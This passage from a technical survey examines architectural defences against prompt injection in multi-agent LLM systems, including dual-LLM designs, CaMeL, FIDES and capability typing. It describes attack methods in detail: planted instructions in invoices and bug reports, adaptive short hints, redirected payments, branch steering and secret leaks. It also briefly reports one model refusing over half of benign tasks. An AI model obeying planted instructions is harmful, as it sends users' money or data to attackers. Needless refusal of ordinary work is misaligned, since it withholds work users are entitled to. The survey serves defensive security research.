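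The drop from 92 successes to 2 is the strongest evidence here for dividing the agent. The drop from 2 to 0 could easily be chance, since a defence that let through 0.31% of attacks on average would still stop all 649 about one time in seven. The undefended agent's 100% attack success rate is probably too high, because Cheng and Tsao chose attacks that had already worked on it once and don't report running them again. Since a model's behaviour varies from run to run, some would probably have failed the second time even without a defence. This makes every defence look somewhat better than it is, but it doesn't explain why two agents did so much better than structured output.

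### Why planted content still reached the actor

Even with both defences, injected content appeared in 63.7% of the reader's summaries. The reader has to report what an email contains, and the planted text is part of the email. The named fields didn't keep it out because some of them, such as the body summary, hold free text.

A simple program checked each summary for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and common injection phrases. Cheng and Tsao set it to flag suspicious summaries without blocking them, to measure how much got through. In a real deployment, the program would reject or clean what it flagged. It would still miss instructions that the reader agent had reworded, and the 63.7% may be too low for the same reason.

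In most runs, the agent with the send tool read content that came from the attacker but did not obey it. Cheng and Tsao attribute this to the content arriving without the framing that had made it persuasive, which is plausible, but they did not test it separately. They also write that the defence holds however convincing an injection is. This is true of the reader, which cannot send email, but the actor can, and its resistance to the attacks depended on how GPT-5 mini responded to the summaries it read.

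The experiment tested one model on one kind of task, summarising emails, and nobody adapted the attacks to the two-agent design. The task gave the actor no good reason to send anything, whereas the office assistant's sender has to email suppliers every week. Cheng and Tsao also don't report how well the divided system did its ordinary work, which matters because a system that did nothing would also have scored 0%.

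Tool limits alone were far less effective in Paul and Nandy's tests, where 31% of injections through messages between agents still succeeded, compared with Cheng and Tsao's 0.31%. Paul and Nandy tested older models against revised attacks, which may explain as much of the difference as the designs do.

### An attack adapted to the split

In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) adapted an attack to their own defence. Their reader sees the untrusted content and everything the actor has done so far, then sends the actor a hint of at most 100 characters about the next step. They had noticed that successful injections against the strongest models tend to be long, so they expected a short hint to leave too little room for one. A language-model detector also screens each hint.

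The researchers tested the design with GPT-5.2 on 232 programming tasks in which the agent had to repair software after reading a stranger's bug report. Ordinary injections succeeded 97.0% of the time against a single agent and 0% of the time against the divided system. The divided system solved 62.5% of the tasks, about the same as the single agent's 61.2%. When the researchers allowed no communication between reader and actor, the system was just as secure but solved none of the tasks, because the actor did not know what the bug was. At least in work like this, the reader has to pass some information to the actor.

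For the adapted attack, Hu and colleagues first optimised short messages against the actor and then planted text in the bug report to make the reader pass these messages to the actor. In a separate test of this second step, the reader did so every time. When they ran the whole system, malicious hints got past the detector in 57 of the 232 tasks, and in 11 of those, or 4.7% of all tasks, the actor carried out the attacker's instruction.

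The researchers repeated the 11 successful attacks five times each, and none of the 55 repetitions worked. They attribute the original successes to the model's randomness. This is only partly reassuring, because a stranger can usually file many bug reports and so retry an attack. The result also confirms, as the OpenClaw summaries suggested, that even very short free text can still manipulate the acting agent that reads it. Hu and colleagues offer no formal guarantee.

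### Messages with no room for an instruction

A stricter design removes free text from what the reader sends the actor. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) allows only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. A single value of these types can't spell out an attacker's own instruction, but a long series could, so the design also limits the length of any list the reader sends. The paper tests the design on three tasks.

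| Task and model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping, GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling meetings, GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs, GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The zeros are more informative than the zero in the OpenClaw experiment because they follow from the design rather than from how the actor reacts to an attacker's words. How much performance the agent loses depends on the task. The scheduling agent lost none, because a person's free times fit into a list of time slots. A bug report is harder to reduce to fixed values. The reader could give the actor a category of bug, file numbers and line numbers, but not the reporter's explanation of what had gone wrong, and the agent fixed about a third fewer bugs. Jacob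 and colleagues also had to do considerable testing to choose suitable fields for that task.

They acknowledge that their method does not stop an attacker from deceiving the reader into returning false or irrelevant values. In the shopping task, the reader scored each product review from 0 to 10 for how strongly it supported the product, and gave it another score for relevance. Planted text in a review could presumably change that review's scores. The actor used the median across all reviews, so one false score would usually make little difference. The test included only one poisoned review per product, and an attacker who could post many might have more effect.

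The office assistant has only one invoice for each payment, so it cannot use a median. Suppose text planted in the supplier's invoice leads the mail reader to report a thief's account number instead of the supplier's. The report has all the right fields and contains no instruction, so it would pass both a format check and an injection detector. The orchestrator is unlikely to question it either, because the models in Wang and Mannby's tests readily adopted false reports from their own workers. It would then order the $500 payment that the user asked for, but to the wrong account. The system could catch this by comparing the account number with the one in the company's supplier records, as long as the mail reader cannot change those records and nobody else has altered them.

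## How can an orchestrator direct work on data it never reads?

The attacks on orchestrators described so far worked because text that a stranger had influenced reached the orchestrator's context. For many tasks, the orchestrator doesn't need to read such text. Software can instead give it references, which are names that stand for stored values, so that it can pass the data on without reading it.

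### The dual-LLM pattern

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request and decides which tools to call, but never reads untrusted content. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads that content instead. Willison advised developers to assume that the quarantined model could "go rogue at any moment".

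The privileged model and the quarantined model are connected by trusted code, which is ordinary software that neither model controls. This code runs the tools, stores each result under a name such as $VAR1, and gives the privileged model only the name. Neither model can look up the stored value itself, so when the privileged model uses $VAR1 in a later request, the trusted code substitutes the value before passing the request to a tool or to the quarantined model.

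Willison allowed the privileged model to see the quarantined model's answer only if the answer had to come from a fixed list of categories and trusted code had checked that it was on the list. Jacob and colleagues later based their restricted messages on the same idea.

### Forwarding an invoice

Suppose the user asks the office assistant to find the supplier's invoice and forward it to accounts. The orchestrator is the privileged model and the mail reader is the quarantined one, so the mail reader loses its access to the inbox and trusted code fetches the mail instead. To keep the example simple, the sender is for now an email function with no language model.

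| Step | What the orchestrator sees | What the mail reader sees | What trusted code does and holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | The request | Nothing | Holds the address of the accounts department, from the company's directory |
| The orchestrator asks for the week's mail | The name $VAR1 | Nothing | Fetches the emails and stores them as $VAR1 |
| The orchestrator asks the mail reader to pick out the supplier's invoice from $VAR1 | The name $VAR2 | The full emails, including any planted text | Gives the emails to the mail reader and stores the email it picks as $VAR2 |
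| The orchestrator asks the sender to forward $VAR2 to accounts | Confirmation that the email went out | Nothing | Looks up $VAR2 and sends it to the address in the directory |

Suppose one of the emails contains an instruction to send the staff salaries to an outside address. The mail reader may try to obey, but it can't query the database or send email. At most, it can return something other than the invoice. Unlike the orchestrator in OMNI-LEAK, this one never sees its worker's report, so its next step is the same whatever $VAR2 contains. An attacker might still get the wrong document forwarded to accounts.

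Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and its protection fails if a single programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model. He also warned that the quarantined model's output remains dangerous no matter how many other models process it. Planted text that appears in the final answer could also persuade the user to copy private data to a malicious website.

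### Wrapped text and stored text

Mayes's undated technical disclosure, *Orchestrator-Worker LLM Architecture for Mitigating Prompt Injection via Separated Privileges*, applies this division to an orchestrator and its workers. If the orchestrator has to process a worker's result further, the software wraps the result in special tokens, and developers can train the orchestrator's model to treat anything inside them as inert data. If the result is already the final answer, the software stores it in a variable that the model never views.

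Wrapping text protects the orchestrator much less than storing it in a variable. Wrapped text still enters the orchestrator's context, so its safety depends on how well the training worked and whether an attacker finds wording that overcomes it. David C's objection to markers applies here too. A stored variable keeps the text out of the context, so the text can't influence the orchestrator's model. The disclosure uses wrapped text when the orchestrator has to act on what the worker found, which is when a planted instruction could do the most harm.

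### CaMeL: a plan in code and a label on every value

Keeping the orchestrator from reading the data doesn't guarantee that the data are right. The Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are both in the meeting notes. The privileged model has to ask the quarantined model to find the address, and an attacker who has planted text in the notes can make the quarantined model return a different one. The assistant then follows the steps the user wanted but sends the document to the attacker. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, wrote that this flaw in his design was new to him.

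Debenedetti and colleagues' system, CaMeL (short for Capabilities for Machine Learning), keeps the two models and adds checks on the data:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a complete plan as a program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is trusted code, runs the program. It calls the tools, and it calls the quarantined model whenever the plan needs a piece of information from untrusted text. The plan specifies the form of the answer, such as an email address.
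3. The interpreter attaches a label to every value. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain, the label records where the value came from and who may read it. The interpreter also tracks which values the program derived from which others.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a security policy. This is a short function that examines the tool, the values going into it and their labels, then allows or denies the call and gives a reason.

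If the user asks the office assistant to acknowledge the supplier's invoice, the plan might look like this:

```
invoice = find_email(supplier="Northgate")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the reply address", invoice, EmailAddress)
send_email(to=address, body="We have received your invoice.")
```

The invoice comes from outside the company, so it is labeled untrusted. The address comes from the invoice, so it is untrusted too, even if it looks normal. The body of the email comes from the plan, which the privileged model wrote without seeing any outsider's text. If the policy for `send_email` requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter stops at the third line and either refuses or asks the user to approve the address. If the plan had taken the address from supplier records that only trusted staff can edit, the interpreter would have sent the email without asking for approval.

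Somebody has to write and maintain these policies. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledged this burden and the danger that users who get too many approval requests will start agreeing to everything. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, said that even he finds such policies hard to think through.

The design also has a privacy benefit. The privileged model never receives the contents of the user's files and emails, so a company could buy the planning from a commercial provider and run a smaller quarantined model on its own computers.

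### What CaMeL achieved, and what it costs

Researchers often test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, where some of the data contain injected instructions. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that their approach "effectively solves" the benchmark. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), the approach eliminated nearly all the attacks with comparable task performance.

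Later tests found higher overhead. *ToolFence* (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo with the same model in both roles and found it significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters. CaMeL's model has to write a program, which is typically longer than an ordinary tool call.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five models on AssetOpsBench, in which an orchestrator and four workers carry out industrial maintenance tasks. Running CaMeL separately in every agent reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For two recent models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average loss was 13.4 points. These tasks differ from AgentDojo's, so the figures don't contradict the original result, but a developer shouldn't count on "comparable" performance in a system with several agents.

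Most of the failures happened because the privileged model had to commit to a plan before it saw any data. An ordinary agent can decide to call another tool when a result is unexpected, but a CaMeL agent can only follow branches already in its program. In several AssetOpsBench runs, a worker couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a similar machine or period, and the orchestrator's program continued with that data. The researchers also had to document the structure of every tool's output in advance, because the model could not otherwise write code to process it.

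### Passing references to another agent

The sender was an ordinary function in the invoice example, but in the office assistant it is an agent that receives assignments from the orchestrator in ordinary text. If the interpreter inserts the contents of $VAR2 into an assignment, the sender will read the stranger's words as part of an instruction from its user.

Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each running CaMeL on GPT-5.2. The user asked them to send a summary of the job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. A database record contained a planted instruction to send the information to an outside address as well. This instruction did not affect the SQL worker's program or the orchestrator's, because neither agent's privileged model saw the record. But the orchestrator's program put the summary into the text of the notification worker's assignment. That worker's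 privileged model read the assignment, including the planted instruction, and wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and emailed it to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They also prove that a hierarchy of agents has this weakness whenever any tool output is untrusted and the agents can put one tool's results into their instructions to another agent, even if every agent is secure on its own.

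Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each assignment into a written instruction and a set of variables. The worker's privileged model reads only the instruction, which might tell it to send the provided content to the provided recipient. The worker's program fetches the values when it runs. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so the protection doesn't rely on the orchestrator's model to separate instructions from data correctly. The variables keep their labels, so the worker's interpreter can apply the same policies as the orchestrator's.

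To test this, the researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among two to four workers under an orchestrator. The table shows attack success rates over 949 attacked tasks for each model and setup.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
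| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Separate copies of CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks. The advantage of multi-CaMeL rests on about nine successful attacks out of more than 4,700, although all of them involved boundary laundering. The job-applicant demonstration is better evidence that the problem matters, because an attacker who knows about the weakness can target it. The results for the newest models are hard to interpret. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack with no defence, which may only mean that the benchmark's attacks are too weak for it, and Fable 5 refused more than half of the tasks even when they contained no attack.

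Multi-CaMeL lowered the completion rate only slightly more than CaMeL in each agent did. On AssetOpsBench, the further drop averaged 3.2 points and was less than one point for the two strongest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all these tests without security policies, so the tests measured only whether an attacker could change an agent's plan. A company that also wanted to control where its data went would need policies, which would probably block some legitimate tasks.

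Running CaMeL in each agent stopped OMNI-LEAK in all five trials, because once the SQL worker had read the planted text, it couldn't add a step to open the private table.

### When may the orchestrator look inside a variable?

CaMeL's privileged model writes its plan without seeing any results, even harmless ones. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a less restrictive system from Microsoft. Its planner chooses the agent's actions one at a time and sees the results that are safe to show it.

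FIDES decides what is safe by comparing labels. Each label records whether the data are trusted and who may read them. When data are combined, the result is untrusted if any input is untrusted, and only people who may read all the inputs may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both.

The planner's conversation has a label too, based on everything in it. FIDES shows the planner a value returned by a tool only if the value's label is no more restrictive than the conversation's, so that adding the value would leave the conversation's label unchanged. Otherwise, FIDES stores the value and shows the planner a reference. It can make this decision separately for each field, so the planner might see an email's date but only references to its subject and body. In their tests, Costa and colleagues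 used only the trusted-or-untrusted part of the label to decide what to hide.

The planner can read a variable at any time by calling a tool named `inspect`, but the value's label then affects the whole conversation and what the policies allow. One policy permits a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to take it came from a trusted conversation, so the planner can no longer order a payment after it has read a stranger's invoice in full. Another policy permits a message only if every recipient is allowed to read the information in it.

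To learn something from a variable without losing the use of its tools, the planner can put a question to a quarantined model and restrict the form of the answer. FIDES includes the form in the answer's label, so a policy can accept a yes or no from an untrusted source while rejecting free text. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who wants the assistant to read three emails and create a calendar event if any of them asks for a meeting:

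1. The planner fetches the emails, and FIDES stores their contents in a variable.
2. The quarantined model answers yes or no to the question of whether there is a meeting request.
3. The planner inspects that answer and nothing else.
4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The planner creates the event by passing on that variable, without reading the details.

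The emails can't give the planner a new instruction, but they can influence whether it creates an event and could cause the event to have the wrong details.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, mainly with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

| Environment | Ordinary planner, no policies | Ordinary planner with policies | FIDES with policies |
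|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The researchers counted 152 successful injections against the ordinary planner without policies, and none against any planner with them. With its policies switched off, FIDES still hid data but let 21 injections through, because nothing stopped the planner from opening a variable and continuing. A simpler planner that could never open variables let none through even without policies, but it completed fewer tasks than FIDES.

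Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than an ordinary planner under the same policies, which is a fair comparison between two secured systems. A company that now runs an unprotected agent would care more about the drop in task completion, from about 84% without protection to 50% with FIDES, averaged over the four environments. That is much more than the "modest loss" described in the paper's conclusion. With OpenAI's o1, a better model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, and its average lead over the ordinary planner under policies doubled to 16%.

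The perfect security result also depended on how the researchers labelled the data. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, but nobody labelling a real company's data would have a list of the attacks. They also left restricted answers out of the tests because few of the benchmark's tasks needed them, so the results don't show how well restricted answers work.

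FIDES was supposed to block some of the lost tasks. Many banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and do what it says. An office assistant has the same problem when its user says only "deal with this invoice", because the user is letting whoever wrote the invoice decide what the assistant should do.

### Giving up generality

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) starts from this conflict between flexibility and security. It argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they and their defences depend on the current kind of language model, so developers should restrict what each agent can do. The paper sets out patterns for doing this and applies them to ten cases, from simple operating system assistants to software engineering agents.

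The dual-LLM design is one of these patterns, and both CaMeL and FIDES build on it. CaMeL cannot change its plan after reading data. FIDES can to some extent, but its planner loses access to important tools if it reads too much.

Another pattern, map-reduce, would make the invoice example safer. In Willison's summary of the paper, a coordinator gives each file to a separate worker, which answers only whether the file is one of this month's invoices. The system then sends the relevant files to accounts. The mail reader in the earlier example saw all the week's emails together, so text planted in any of them could influence which one it picked. With a separate worker for each email, planted text can change only the answer about its own email. It could still get a false invoice sent along with the genuine ones, but it couldn't make the system overlook the real one.

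### Masking parts of a web page

References work easily with tools because a model can plan from a tool's description without seeing its output. A web agent, however, has to see the page to know where to click, and the page may show the site's own menus next to strangers' comments. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes software that hides the untrusted parts before the agent sees the page. A page's code usually indicates which parts hold comments, reviews or advertisements, so the software can replace each of these with a placeholder such as "user comment". If the agent needs information about the hidden text, it asks a quarantined model, which can answer only with yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list.

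The researchers tested masking with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 100 tasks across ten websites they had built. The agents completed about as many tasks with masking as without, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. Around 15% of the tasks cost less with masking, perhaps because the agent had less clutter to look through.

On GitLab, a real software development platform, masking made the agents fail some tasks they could otherwise complete. For example, they couldn't say what new feature a user had requested, because the answer was free text from an untrusted part of the page. The agents recovered all the lost tasks when the researchers let the quarantined model return free text that the user had approved, but the security of those tasks then depended on the user noticing anything malicious. In a separate test, none of the strengthened attacks succeeded.

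The guarantee holds only if somebody labels every part of the page correctly and the site's owner is honest. Labelling three real sites by hand took 15 to 30 rules per site. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote rules from the page's structure, with all the text removed so that planted instructions couldn't influence it. It reportedly missed none of the untrusted groups of elements on Reddit, about 7% on Booking.com and about 11% on GitLab. A single missed comment box would be enough to let an attacker's text reach the agent, so these automatic labels can't yet support a guarantee.

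### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL checks each tool call immediately before it happens. If the last step of a long plan breaks a policy, the system has already run the earlier steps and may have to undo them. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, examines the whole plan before any tool runs. It converts the plan into a simplified model of all the paths it could take, then uses a model checker to search those paths systematically for one that breaks a rule. In the office assistant, the rule might be that no payment comes before an approval. If the checker finds a violation, it returns the offending path, which the privileged model can use to repair the plan. CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans, and rules that depend on actual values can be checked only when the plan runs.

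Python makes this kind of advance checking difficult. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists several problems, including that Python doesn't fix the types of values before a program runs and that errors can change which code runs next. The paper recommends a language designed for security instead.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with an existing language, Scala 3. In its system, TACIT, the agent acts by writing Scala code. The agent can read a file or use the network only through a capability, an object that carries permission, like those Hardy preferred. Scala's compiler works out which capabilities each piece of code could use and rejects code that breaks the rules before any of it runs.

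Suppose an agent has to compare confidential contracts and summarise the changes. It receives each contract inside a wrapper called `Classified`, which a user with the right clearance can open but the agent can't. The agent can pass the wrapper a function to apply to the contract. The compiler accepts only functions that hold no capabilities, so a function that also saves the text to a file or sends it over the network doesn't compile. A permitted function can compare two versions of a contract or have an isolated language model summarise them, and its result goes back into a wrapper.

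CaMeL relies on the privileged model to turn the user's request faithfully into a plan. TACIT aims to stop an agent from leaking classified data even if its model is malicious or under an attacker's control, which makes it relevant to a steered orchestrator. Planted text can still influence the agent, but any code the agent writes as a result has to pass the compiler.

Odersky and colleagues report that agents could write this kind of code with no significant loss in task performance. The main burden is on developers, who have to give each agent a suitable set of capabilities and decide which data to classify. The system also depends on the compiler and its supporting library being correct, and the Scala feature that tracks capabilities is still experimental.

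## What can an attacker still do when the orchestrator holds only references?

An orchestrator that handles only references can't receive new instructions from the text of a stranger's email, but the email still determines what some of those references stand for. An attacker can use this to redirect a payment or learn private information even when the orchestrator follows its own plan exactly.

### A false account number

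An attacker can still make a reference stand for a false value of the right type. If text planted in the Northgate invoice makes the mail reader return a thief's account number, every step of the orchestrator's plan still runs in the intended order, and the $500 goes to the thief.

CaMeL's labels can stop this payment because they let a policy block any payee or amount that came from the invoice. The plan then has to take the account number from the company's supplier records. Nikolaou and colleagues give a policy like this for a tool that sends money.

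A label doesn't show whether a value is correct. The account number on a genuine invoice gets the same untrusted label as a forged one, so the policy refuses both. A number from the supplier records passes even if someone has tampered with the record. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) assumes in his proofs that attackers can't write to any source the system trusts, and he notes that a calendar open to outsiders' invitations violates this assumption. A supplier table that strangers can fill in through a web form would too.

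Sometimes there is no trusted record. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) give the example in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* of a user who asks an agent to find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send $50. Somebody has to decide to trust the web page, and in their system a program does so explicitly with a command called `endorse`, which relabels an untrusted value as trusted. They consider this reasonable when the value must come from a small fixed set. If the set has *n* members, the attacker has at most log₂ *n* bits of influence over the result and can't introduce a value of their own.

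The office assistant could choose suppliers this way. The mail reader would pick one of, say, 32 suppliers in the company's records, and trusted code would look up the account. Planted text would then have five bits of influence. It could cause a payment to the wrong supplier, which is still a loss if the attacker is one of the 32, but it couldn't add a new account. Endorsing an eight-digit account number directly would be far riskier, because with 100 million possible values the attacker could choose almost any account. The assistant could also ask the user to approve the number, but this helps only if the user compares it with something other than the invoice.

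### When the content decides what happens next

If the user says only "deal with this invoice", an orchestrator that can't read the document can't determine whether it is a bill, a reminder or a credit note, but it can plan for each case in advance. For a bill that matches an order, the plan proposes a payment. For a reminder about a bill the company has already paid, the plan drafts a reply. Anything else goes to the user. The mail reader reports which case applies, and the interpreter follows that branch.

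*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tests the limits of this approach with agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. They are a hard case because they normally look at the screen before every action. In the paper's system, CaMeL-NOVA, the planner writes the whole program before seeing anything. While the program runs, a quarantined vision model describes the screen. Another quarantined model compares the description with a condition the planner predicted, such as whether a cookie notice is visible, and returns yes or no. The interpreter uses the result to choose a branch.

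The plans become long. On AgentDojo, the average CaMeL plan had 52 lines of code, about five tool calls and four branches. The average CaMeL-NOVA plan had 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches. About half of its steps never ran because they covered situations that didn't arise.

The researchers tested the system on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice, and report that isolation preserved up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. That figure comes from 109 tasks, apparently the ones that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without isolation. With isolation, and with Claude still reading the screen, the system completed 31 of them (28.4%) on the first attempt and 62 (56.9%) in at least one of five attempts. Achieving the higher rate in practice would require someone to pick out the plan that works. Repeated attempts may be acceptable for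 changing a font, but an assistant that tries a supplier payment five times could pay the supplier on every attempt.

The comparison also starts from a weak baseline. To save time and money, Foerster and colleagues limited the undefended agents to 15 steps, and Claude scored 37.7% on OSWorld, compared with a published 58.1%. With UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model, the score was 24.4% without isolation and 29.0% with it, but the isolated system was allowed three attempts and the undefended one apparently only one. On first attempts alone, the isolated system would have scored about 22%.

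Better planners may reduce the loss. With five attempts on the same 60 tasks, changing the model that read the screen changed the score by only about three percentage points. But nine planners, all from 2025 or earlier, differed widely, and the best, GPT-5, completed 12 of 17 test tasks. CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A version based on FIDES, which plans one step at a time, performed about as well but used 29.6 times as many.

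### Steering between planned branches

When an agent plans its steps ahead, an attacker can't add a step but can still influence which planned step runs. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their tests, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan contained a routine for closing such notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and landed on a site the attacker controlled.

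CaMeL's policies offer little protection here. A policy for sending email can check the recipient, but a policy can't evaluate a click on the screen without knowing what is displayed there. The researchers therefore left the policies out and tried two other checks. One compared the screenshot with the page's code, and the other used additional models for a second opinion. Some attacks got past each check, and stricter settings also blocked legitimate tasks.

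The office assistant has an advantage because its tools have clear meanings, so a policy can check the payee and amount of a payment. A stranger could still steer it by planting text that makes the mail reader classify a reminder as a new bill. The assistant would then propose paying Northgate another $500. A policy that checks only the payee would allow this because the supplier and account are correct. Trusted code should also check whether the company has already paid that invoice number.

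An attacker has more difficulty steering a plan that requires several answers to agree. Foerster and colleagues note that one false answer may be enough to misdirect a common routine such as closing a notice, while a plan for transferring funds may require several coordinated false answers. This is a reason to make a payment depend on the order records as well as the mail reader's report.

### Secrets that leak through choices

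An agent can reveal a secret without sending it. Suppose Northgate emails the company about a price rise. The assistant's plan is to give the quarantined model the email and the company's private notes on Northgate, and ask it whether the email is urgent. The assistant will reply "We will answer today" if it is and "We will answer this week" if it isn't. But text planted in the email can make the model answer "urgent" only if the notes show that the company would pay more than $550. Northgate can then tell from the reply whether the company would pay that much.

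The strictest protection against such leaks is noninterference, which means that changing a secret never changes anything an outsider can see. The assistant would meet this standard if, given the same email, it sent Northgate the same messages whatever price limit was in the notes. In the example above, the messages change with the limit, so the assistant fails.

Dongol argues that noninterference is too strict for many useful agents because they reveal private information on purpose, as an assistant does when it tells people when its user is free for a meeting. He compares each agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same controls but never obeys planted instructions. An agent is relatively secure if an attacker can use it to tell two secrets apart only when the attacker could also do so by giving the reference agent some input. Tricking the assistant into sending the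 calendar therefore gains the attacker nothing, because a genuine meeting request would have produced it, but tricking it into adding a password reset code does, because no input would make the reference agent reveal the code.

He proved results for 25 small agents and checked the proofs with Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Three of the agents use the dual-LLM design, and two of those three have labels like CaMeL's.

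| Dual-LLM agent | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | Sends a reply that the quarantined model wrote after seeing an email and private notes | Leaks, because planted text can make the model quote the notes |
| Labels | Does the same, but trusted code refuses to send anything derived from the notes | No leak if outsiders can't see refused requests, but honest replies fail too |
| Labels and a branch | Sends "1" or "0", depending on the quarantined model's answer | Leaks, because both values are public and pass the check |

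The labelled agent in the second row is secure however the quarantined model behaves, but only because it never sends the outsider anything.

Its refusals can also leak information. An outsider who can see a refused request and its contents, perhaps in an error message or a public log, learns what the quarantined model tried to send. Revealing only the name of the refused tool was harmless for this agent, but in another of Dongol's examples, a private setting determined whether the agent could use a tool, so a refusal revealed the setting. The office assistant should therefore report a blocked email to its user and send no automatic notice to the stranger.

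An agent can also leak a secret through what it reads. If planted text makes the agent open one of two web pages depending on the secret, whoever runs the site can see which page it opened. Controls that cover only outgoing messages would miss this.

Dongol also proves that a simpler control makes an agent relatively secure, whatever its plan. When the agent first reads untrusted content, trusted code permanently removes every tool an injection could use. The proof assumes that each injection makes a single tool call and that the model's timing doesn't depend on the secret. The control suits an assistant that only summarises mail, but one that has to answer mail would lose its send tool.

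Relative security can also miss the leak of a whole password. If the reference agent tells an outsider whether a single guess at the password is right, an injection that sends the whole password still satisfies the definition, because for any two passwords there is a guess that would distinguish them. Dongol defines a stricter version that rules this out. His framework doesn't cover systems with several agents, or harmful actions that reveal nothing, such as the payment to the thief.

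### Strict mode and what still escapes it

The branching agent in Dongol's table corresponds to CaMeL's normal mode, where labels follow data from one value to the next but ignore the conditions that determine which step runs. CaMeL also has a strict mode, which adds a condition's label to the values that depend on that condition. In the Northgate example, the choice of reply depends on private notes, so both replies become private and the interpreter blocks both. Dongol leaves strict mode for future work.

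Garby and colleagues describe a leak that appears to survive this stricter tracking. Suppose a program sets a public flag to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if the company's bank balance is low. When the balance is low, CaMeL marks the changed flag as secret. When the balance is high, the program skips that line and the flag stays public, even though "yes" now reveals that the balance is high. A later step can use the flag to decide whether to email an outsider. Security researchers have known about this problem for decades, and one remedy is to stop any program that tries to change public information because of a secret condition.

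Garby and colleagues found another leak in the way CaMeL handles failed plans. When a plan fails, ordinary software outside the interpreter requests a new one from the planner, and that software does not track labels. Whether a policy blocked an attempt may depend on a secret. Learning whether one attempt was blocked reveals at most one bit, which most systems of this kind tolerate, but repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret. Garby and colleagues avoid this in their own agent, Randori, by having the planner test its plan on artificial data until it works, and only then running it on the real accounts.

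They also criticise FIDES for deliberately relaxing its protection. It doesn't track secrets through every decision based on data, and it can let small answers such as yes or no past a policy. Each choice is defensible, but a reviewer of a particular run can't tell whether an answer that got through was harmless or a leak.

Randori runs on LLMbda, a small programming language in which every value and every conversation with a model has a label. Garby and colleagues prove a form of noninterference for all LLMbda programs, including those in which a model writes new code and runs it. Secret inputs can't influence public results, except by affecting whether the program finishes. Because models answer partly at random, the theorem is about the probabilities of results. They also prove that endorsing untrusted data can't cause a secret to leak. They checked the proofs with Lean, another proof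 checker, and the verified program includes the interpreter that calls the model.

These theorems depend on developers labelling the data correctly. They also don't protect the $500 once a program has endorsed a false account number, because endorsement exists to let untrusted data affect a trusted action.

### References that point to the wrong value

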